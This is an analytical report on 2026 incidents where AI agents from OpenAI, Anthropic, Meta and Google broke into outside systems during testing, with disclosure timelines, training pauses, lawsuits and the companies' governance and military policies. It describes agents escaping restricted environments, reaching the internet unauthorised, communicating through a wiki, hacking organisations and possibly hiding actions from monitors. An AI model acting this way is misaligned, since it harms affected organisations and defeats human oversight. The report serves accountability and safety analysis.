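Both companies' models seem to behave worst when they get stuck. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found the most misaligned behaviour when agents had plenty of time and computing power for a task that might be impossible. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude also looked elsewhere after failing to reach its fictional target. OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent, which makes a model more useful for long tasks but also more likely to keep looking for a way around a barrier.

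In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

### Meta, Google and the shared contractor

Meta said one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had accidentally given the model internet access, according to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. Anthropic had also been using Irregular's test environments, so an integrated developer and an independent one had similar failures through the same supplier. Owning data centres did not protect Meta, because the failure arose in a test it had outsourced.

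Because the two companies shared a contractor, their incidents aren't independent evidence of how careful each one is. But both could have checked whether the machines were online before starting. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Meta's account.

Google's incident happened during a test in May. The company confirmed it around 19 September, after a press report. It is unclear how Google discovered the problem or when it told those affected.

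xAI can't get credit for having no established incident. Its safety team was tiny for most of 2025, and a team that small may not notice what an agent does during a test. OpenAI claims that "every major AI lab" has identified this problem, though it has an interest in making its own record look normal.

### How long each company took

A dash in the table marks a date that is not established. Where only the month is known, the delay is a range.

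| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to victims | Public disclosure | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June | — | — | September | 9–17 weeks |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 13–17 weeks |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | — | — | — | September | — |
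| Meta: one company | — | — | — | 5 August | — |
| Google: one test | May | — | — | About 19 September | 16–20 weeks |
| xAI | None established | — | — | — | — |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect it with its own agents, while Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks to discover its earliest incident. OpenAI's delay was short largely because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it. OpenAI took 55 days to understand how serious the problem was, counting from 26 May, when agents first got onto the internet without permission.

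Both companies acted quickly to notify the affected organisations once they knew about the incidents. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day. Anthropic found its three incidents on a Friday and tried to contact the organisations on the Monday, but had not reached one of them when it published its account. The two it reached had not noticed anything, so they remained exposed over the weekend to a problem that only Anthropic and its contractor could have told them about.

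Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary than OpenAI's. Anthropic's victims hadn't detected the break-ins, so the company could probably have kept quiet for some time. OpenAI would probably have been identified anyway, because Hugging Face's investigation had found traces that led back to OpenAI's systems. But Anthropic started looking for break-ins only after OpenAI went public, so OpenAI deserves some of the credit for Anthropic's disclosure.

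OpenAI was less open about another episode, which it apparently never disclosed. Agents had been using a German wiki to communicate, and its moderators began deleting their pages in June. According to Fortune (2026), outside researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with apparent links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI's staff had known about the agents and shut them down. If they are right, OpenAI knew about some of its agents' behaviour months before the public did.

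### Outside investigations

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement, and the outside researchers published their own findings. But OpenAI set the terms of their review. Fortune reports that the review covered roughly the week of the break-in and left out the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the researchers couldn't judge everything that had gone wrong since May.

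Anthropic promised METR access to all the transcripts of its incidents and some access to the models. This is a broad offer, but Anthropic was still planning the review at the end of August. Its own description of the incidents leaves questions for METR to answer. For example, Anthropic says only that the database Opus 4.7 reached held "production data", without specifying whether this included customer or business records.

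A later review by METR and Redwood shows why outside access matters. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

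### Did the pauses end?

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. Three days later, Sam Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI restarted its large frontier training run on 28 August under stricter security requirements but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

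OpenAI began the second pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It restarted training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the restart 22 days later, on 23 October, when the company published *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

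OpenAI used the second pause to test its defences by having teams of agents attack them. The agents escaped from their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws it had found and cut its training environments off from the internet. It said it had found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out a more difficult way out, which matters when the agents are good at finding them.

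Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. It also temporarily halted some training and reorganised its security work, according to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database. It is unclear whether every restriction has ended. In November, Anthropic separately announced a six-week delay to its next model. That delay could still be in effect in early December.

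Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. It is unclear whether the delay was related to the break-in Meta had disclosed in August. It is also unclear what Google changed after its May test.

The clearest pauses came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two independent developers, which depend most on outside money. This counts against the idea that investors' demands make stopping impossible. But they also had the most serious known incidents, and an 11-day pause is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended halts that the companies' written commitments once described.

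### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

In late September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. This was a more expensive decision than a short training pause, because OpenAI had planned to sell the model in October.

In November OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. It rated both models Critical for hacking and High for biological and chemical risks. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded by adding monitoring and tightening its filters on dangerous requests.

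Filters mainly stop people from misusing a model, but the problem with GPT-6.1 was that the model itself exceeded its instructions. Monitoring is more relevant because it could catch an agent doing this. It is not established how GPT-6.2 performed on the tests that stopped GPT-6.1. Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheats, which is mildly reassuring, but the finding came after the release and Gray Swan has ties to OpenAI.

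### The lawsuits

The first legal moves came in the autumn. Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily block OpenAI from developing new models unless an outside group had approved its safety measures. A California non-profit sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue and believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

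On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI. They asked a judge to stop all five from developing or releasing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They argue that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. The suit relies partly on executives' warnings about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The suit treats the five companies alike, so it isn't evidence that xAI's agents broke into anything.

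California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a narrower case against OpenAI alone on 16 November. He alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI admitted to his office losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the investigation. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

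California is suing OpenAI for financial penalties and changes to the company's practices, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for an industry-wide problem, and pointed to its technical report, the independent review and its notices to affected organisations.

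The main US federal hacking law requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks into a system without a person telling it to. A negligence claim would depend more on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI's warnings in May and June would probably help a plaintiff show that it could, and each new incident makes it harder for any developer to claim otherwise.

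### Why the incident counts mislead

California counts at least 80 losses of control by OpenAI, and Anthropic has disclosed four incidents. These numbers count different things, so they can't be used to compare how dangerous the companies are. Anthropic combined four runs against one company into a single incident, and some of OpenAI's losses of control may not have harmed any outsider.

Companies also differ in how many chances their agents have to break into outside systems. Agents have more chances when a company runs more tests, with more capable models and fewer safeguards. Anthropic found a break-in in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. In the British government test, agents with open internet access overstepped in about one run in 12. OpenAI has not published a comparable total number of runs for its 80 cases, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

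Someone also has to notice a break-in before it can be counted. OpenAI's count rose partly because many people were looking, inside and outside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers traced OpenAI's agents to a dozen more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. No other developer is known to have faced such a thorough outside search. Reports from victims can't replace one, because some victims never notice that an agent has been in their systems, as Anthropic's case shows.

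Incomplete disclosure further reduces the number of publicly known cases. California says OpenAI's 80 cases are more than the company had announced and outsiders had found. Google's incident became public through the press. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes everything can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

Suppose two developers each have 20 break-ins by their agents. One detects 80% of them and discloses every case it finds, so the public hears about 16. The other detects 20% and discloses half of those, so the public hears about two. The more open company appears eight times as dangerous, although both had the same number of break-ins.

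## Do mission and legal form hold under commercial and political pressure?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the US military could use Claude, and lost a contract worth up to $200 million. This is the clearest recent case of any of the five companies losing money to keep a promise. But Anthropic's chief executive made that choice, and the trust that is supposed to protect the company's mission had no publicly known role. Hardly anyone at the five companies has ever used a formal power to overrule a chief executive on safety.

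### Who can overrule the chief executive?

| | Legal form | Who could overrule the chief executive on safety | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Public benefit corporation, listed since November 2026 | The board; a trust elects most of its directors | B |
| **OpenAI** | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | The foundation and its Safety and Security Committee | C |
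| **Google DeepMind** | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Google's chief executive and Alphabet's board | C- |
| **Meta** | Ordinary listed company | The board, but Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes that elect it | D+ |
| **xAI** | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | SpaceX's board, but Elon Musk dominates the voting | F |

The grades come from the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. They partly reward legal form itself, so they can't show that legal form works.

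Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. It can't dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to dismiss him.

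OpenAI nearly lost its equivalent, which is control by a non-profit parent. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control, saying that it needed to raise more money. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan. The OpenAI Foundation still controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the whole business. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation has a large financial stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time of the October 2025 reorganisation, according to the Future of Life Institute.

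Google DeepMind has no comparable body. Its head reports to Google's chief executive, and Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of the shareholder votes.

Zuckerberg has roughly 60% of the votes at Meta because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Shareholders raised concerns about children's safety at annual meetings for years, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Shareholders have no more power to change Meta's policy on AI safety.

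xAI did give up public benefit status. It became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023, a month after its founding, but ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. Its lawyers were still describing it as a benefit corporation a year later, in a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of abandoning its own mission. xAI dropped the status 21 months before SpaceX bought it, so the merger can't be the cause. The episode shows how little protection the legal form offers when the person in control no longer wants it.

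### Whistleblower policies and what happened to staff

Employees are often the first to know that a company is ignoring its safety policy. The Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblower policy out of 10, based on 29 features in five groups. It gave no points for features it had no information about, which penalises companies that keep their policies private.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
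|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average** | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Ways to report | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's is the strongest on AI, with explicit protection for staff who report violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. But it scored zero on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, which OpenAI and Google both have. This is a serious gap at a company whose founders have so much control. None of the five companies scored any points for watching for retaliation after an investigation ends.

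The top four scores are close together, but the companies' records differ much more:

- **Meta** got an emergency arbitration ruling that stops Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.
- **Google** dismissed more than 50 employees in 2024 after protests over its work for the Israeli government. An AI engineer at DeepMind has since claimed that the company dismissed him unfairly for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google denies.
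- **OpenAI** fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination, and nobody has proved that her objection was the reason. Before a public dispute in 2024, OpenAI had used exit agreements that could cost former staff their shares if they criticised it.
- **xAI** has no well-known retaliation case, but anonymous employees leaked documents in 2025 about a project that asked more than 200 staff to record their faces to train Grok.
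- **Anthropic** publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, and no retaliation case against it is publicly known.

Google's policy scored almost as well as Anthropic's, so a good score does not reliably predict how a company treats critics. Anthropic has a better record, but it is younger, has only about 5,300 employees, and has had fewer opportunities for disputes with them. Several of the cases at Google and Meta were also unrelated to AI safety.

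### The Pentagon contract

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. It set two limits on their use. The military couldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the final decision. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful use". Amodei refused, and the dispute escalated quickly, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* sets out:

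- **27 February 2026:** President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in its work.
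- **27 August:** A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside a parallel designation under another law.
- **25 September:** A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the ban by two votes to one.

The two courts reached different results because they applied different laws. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Lin decided that openly enforcing a contract's limits was neither. She also found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

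The law in the Washington case also covers a supplier that might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but ruled that what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't let the government blacklist a contractor for honestly enforcing its restrictions.

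Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the government could in principle use the majority's reasoning against any of them. A company that sells to the Pentagon now has a reason to build in fewer limits.

The ban doesn't cover the whole federal government, and Anthropic said after the ruling that it was considering further review.

The contract at stake in the refusal was worth at most about 4% of the $4.6 billion that Anthropic took in during 2025, and the company's revenue has since grown very quickly. But Amodei couldn't have known in February how far the government would go. If it had barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, the ban could have threatened the company's survival, because its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all hold defence contracts. An integrated developer would have been less exposed to that kind of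 pressure.

The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's mission affects its decisions. But Anthropic dropped its old pause commitment in the same week. It lost one customer by refusing the Pentagon, whereas it could have lost its place at the frontier by pausing alone. Its mission seems to have been strong enough for it to accept the smaller loss. However, the military limits were also clear and already applied, while the pause depended on thresholds that Anthropic had found hard to measure.

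### The school strike in Iran

Anthropic's limits allow many military uses of Claude. The Washington Post reported a link between Claude and an American strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war and killed around 120 children. When Bloomberg asked about it, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a person had made the final decision.

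It is not publicly known what Claude did in the strike, if anything. But Amodei's answer reveals two weaknesses in the limits. Anthropic can't enforce a rule if it doesn't know how a customer is using its model, which is especially hard to find out when the work is classified. The rules also cover only how the model is used, not the consequences. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong of the Future of Life Institute points out that even if a mistake by Claude had led to the strike, it wouldn't have broken the rules.

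A human decision is a weak safeguard if the person approves a machine's recommendations too quickly to check them. Still, a supplier can at least write a rule against particular uses into a contract, which is easier than promising good outcomes in a war. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" and recommended stronger safeguards, but credited its limits on surveillance.

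### How the companies changed their military rules

| | Earlier rule | What changed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Removed both limits in February 2025 | Reported deal to put Gemini on classified networks |
| **OpenAI** | No military use | Dropped the general ban in January 2024 | Classified work, with stated limits |
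| **Meta** | No military use of its Llama models | Exempted the US and four close allies in November 2024, then more allies | Battlefield headsets with the defence company Anduril |
| **xAI** | None known | Launched a government business in July 2025 | Grok available to the military, with little public emphasis on limits |
| **Anthropic** | No military use | Reversed the ban gradually from 2024 | Accepts military work, apart from its two limits |

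Google has moved furthest from its original position. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms reportedly barred any military or surveillance use of the lab's technology. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and at least a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It also dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of those principles.

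Google, an ordinary listed company, might not have won that contract, but it gave up the chance of a much larger sum than Anthropic lost in 2026. This suggests that a company doesn't need a special legal form to turn down military money.

Google's restraint didn't last. In 2022 it became one of four companies on another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion in total. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since before the sale, co-wrote the post announcing Google's new principles. He and his co-author argued that democracies should lead in AI for national security. Staff protest had changed Google's policy in 2018, but it did not in April 2026, when about 600 employees signed a letter against closer military ties. Reports of the classified Gemini deal followed within days.

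Google says that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This is close to Anthropic's position, but Google didn't publicly seek firm guarantees from the Pentagon.

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon for classified work at the height of Anthropic's dispute. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons, then revised the terms after critics argued that they left room for surveillance. If the Pentagon accepted those limits from OpenAI, its dispute with Anthropic was probably less about the limits than about who would enforce them. The appeals court's majority raised a similar concern, writing that Anthropic might redesign Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised.

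Meta's case is different because anyone can download its open Llama models. That always made its ban on military use hard to enforce, so lifting the ban may have changed less in practice. Meta's military headset project is a more active commitment. Soldiers could use the system to order drone strikes by voice and eye movement, but commanders would have to approve each recommended strike.

xAI had no earlier rule to break. In December 2025 the Pentagon chose Grok for a set of AI tools available to about three million military and civilian staff. The scandal over Grok's sexualised images began that same month, and Hegseth announced in January that Grok would go live on the Pentagon's network anyway. The government was evidently willing to buy from a company with a poor safety record while it was pressing Anthropic to give up its limits.

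### What the stock-market listing did to the trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Public shareholders usually press a company to put profit first, so Anthropic divided its shares into five classes to limit their power:

- **Class A** shares, which the public can buy, never carry more than 49.9% of the votes on general matters.
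- **Class F** is a single share with the other 50.1%. The seven co-founders control it through a company called Founder LLC, with one vote each.
- **Class T** is the trust's single share, which lets it elect and remove most of the board.
- **Class E** shares give employees votes on a few special matters.
- **Class N** shares, for partners such as Google and Amazon, normally carry no votes.

This protects Anthropic very well from outside investors. But most of that protection goes to the founders, whom the trust was also supposed to check. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The founders' share keeps its power until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says it is unclear what would happen if the trustees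 decided that the founders had stopped caring about safety and tried to use the trust's majority on the board.

Doubts about the trust predate the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published enough to prove otherwise. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a later reading of the company's charter, found that the trust was better protected, because Anthropic couldn't take away its powers while the trust held its special share. The new structure makes outside investors less likely to revolt, but leaves the trust exposed to the people it is most likely to disagree with.

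Anthropic once presented this weakness as an advantage. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's board crisis in 2023, nervous investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel whether the same could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. Investors want to know that nobody will suddenly dismiss the chief executive, but a safety body needs to be able to do so in an emergency.

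The trust's majority on the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. They may be good at governing large organisations, but neither built his career in AI safety.

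Founder LLC is still a stronger check than any at Meta or SpaceX, since four of the seven founders could outvote Dario Amodei. But all seven have a great deal of money at stake. Amodei's 245 million shares, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, were worth about $20 billion at the reported listing price of $83. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would still leave him about $4 billion. The trustees have no such financial interest, which is a good reason for them to have the final say.

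The listing may strengthen one legal check. Delaware law lets shareholders in a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the stated purpose. Before a listing, the shareholders suing must hold 2% of the shares, but afterwards a group holding $2 million worth can sue. People who own no shares can't bring this kind of suit, even if the company's models harm them.

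Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could afford to delay a model for months. Its compute commitments would make a long pause much harder. It has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, but thezvi thinks its prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

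### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". At least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed it, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up. They make three main charges, each with different evidence.

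Anthropic's prospectus strongly supports the charge that the company is racing towards something it calls dangerous. Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, but the prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presents this as a competitive advantage. Claude reportedly made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Anthropic's usual defence, that less careful companies would go ahead anyway, would justify almost any race.

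**Anthropic has weakened its safety pledges.** This is accurate, but it is equally true of Google, OpenAI and Meta.

The evidence that Anthropic lobbies for rules that suit itself is mixed. The Center for AI Safety alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting regulation. Anthropic did endorse California's SB 53 in 2025, although a company can support a law and still push for a weaker version of it. The AI Safety Index's reviewers judged Anthropic's engagement on policy more favourably than OpenAI's or Google's.

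The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Tegmark signed even though his own institute's index ranks Anthropic first. The conclusion and the ranking are compatible, because a company can rank first with a C+.

Some of the critics have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin, a signatory, co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. These ties are a reason to check the critics' claims, but Anthropic's own documents support the first two charges.

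Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National and appears not to have published a detailed reply since. In October it had declined to answer the Los Angeles Times because of rules restricting what a company can say before a listing. It comes closest to an answer in its prospectus, where it argues that building reliable and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. But Anthropic wouldn't need a trust to protect its mission from shareholders if the market reliably rewarded safety.

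### Which powers has anyone used?

OpenAI's non-profit board is the only one of these bodies known to have dismissed a chief executive, Sam Altman, and it had to reinstate him five days later.

Anthropic's trust has used its power to choose directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. It isn't publicly known to have removed a director, stopped a release or objected when Anthropic weakened its pause commitment. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have influenced the company's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but it hasn't been publicly credited with stopping a model. The boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX aren't known to have overruled an executive on AI safety either.

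These bodies could have influence without a public confrontation, because executives may drop a plan they expect a board to reject. Outsiders can't see how often that happens.

The people who control these companies have used their powers more visibly to remove limits or silence critics than to uphold the mission. xAI's owners ended its status as a benefit corporation, Google's leaders deleted its ban on weapons work, and Meta's lawyers enforced an agreement against a former employee. When pressure did make a company keep to its mission, it usually came from people with no formal role in running the company, such as Google's staff in 2018 and the critics who appealed to two attorneys general over OpenAI in 2025.

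## What changed when a company's ownership or leadership changed?

Safety practices often changed after a company got a new owner or new leaders, but something else nearly always changed at the same time. At OpenAI, testing before releases became much shorter after most of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman left and many of the safety staff later left too. At xAI, much of the safety trouble began before SpaceX took over the company.

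Comparing a company before and after a change of owner or leader leaves fewer other differences than comparing Google with Anthropic, because many of the staff, products and customers stay the same. But between 2023 and 2026, models became far more capable, competition increased and the first safety laws took effect. Any of these could have changed a company's conduct without a new owner or leader.

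### DeepMind inside Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal, but never named its members. DeepMind stayed in London with its own management and research agenda, so its daily work changed little at first.

DeepMind's health team was an exception. In 2016 DeepMind promised never to link British patients' hospital data to Google's products, and it appointed an outside panel to review the team's work. Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb the team, and the panel closed. There is no evidence that Google used the records for other products, but the reorganisation removed the people best placed to check. Although this case concerns privacy rather than severe risks, it shows that closer control by a parent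 company can end a safeguard.

DeepMind's founders campaigned for legal independence from Google, but failed in 2021. They had wanted a structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI, The Wall Street Journal reported. Google's refusal had no obvious effect on safety, perhaps because DeepMind had no chatbot on the market. In September 2022 DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow, which it had trained to follow rules against harmful answers, but did not release it.

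In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Demis Hassabis in charge of both. The new unit had to build Gemini, which Google needed for its most important products. Its record since then is mixed:

- In May 2024 it published its first safety framework, which neither laboratory had before the merger.
- In February 2025 it weakened the framework's pause commitment.
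- In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.
- In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it was holding back some research papers on generative AI for six months, partly to protect Google's commercial position.

In 2022, DeepMind probably wouldn't have released a model without its safety report, if only because it released so few products. But the merger may not have caused this change in practice. Google launched Bard, its hurried answer to ChatGPT, a month before it merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Competition with OpenAI therefore seems to have caused both the rush to release products and the merger, although DeepMind could have avoided the rush more easily as a separate company.

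### Google's risk team after Hassabis

Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind in August 2026. Within a month, Google was moving about 90 responsible AI staff from DeepMind to global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). These staff assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

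Some people inside Google worried that the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that a team in another department may see a model later, although testers need to see it while its developers can still change it. The team's new managers also have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, which gives them a reason to dislike alarming results.

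However, the testers no longer work for the executive responsible for launching Gemini. This could make it easier for them to object to a release, if someone senior listens. Whether they can delay a model matters more than which department they are in, and Google doesn't specify in its published framework who can delay one.

The timing is consistent with leadership mattering, but Google was making many other changes that summer. It had recently disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, the protein-structure program for which Hassabis won a Nobel Prize, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that it was also gathering its AI leaders in California to compete better with those two companies. Google might therefore have moved its risk team no matter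 who was in charge.

Hassabis's influence may also have faded before his title changed in August, so comparing practices before and after that date may be imprecise. ITPro quotes a memo in which Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on outside engagements and that they had long discussed a new role for him.

It's too early to judge the results. Google's one confirmed break-in by an AI agent happened in May, while Hassabis was still chief executive. Gemini 4 later did very well at resisting hidden instructions, but Nolan reports that Hassabis's farewell note mentioned it by name, so Google had been developing it before he stepped down. The first model Google develops entirely under the new arrangement will be a better test.

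### xAI before and after SpaceX

xAI got a new owner and kept the same leader. At Meta, the owner stayed the same while a new executive took charge of AI. The latest two editions of the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute based on evidence up to 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026, give a before-and-after comparison for xAI. For Meta, both editions came after the new executive arrived.

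| | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Meta, December 2025 | Meta, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall score** | 1.17 | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Risk assessment | D | D- | D | D+ |
| Current harms | F | F | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | C | D | D- | D+ |

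xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026, roughly halfway between the two cut-off dates. It then fell from fourth place to seventh. On its own, this looks like evidence that joining a larger company made xAI less careful.

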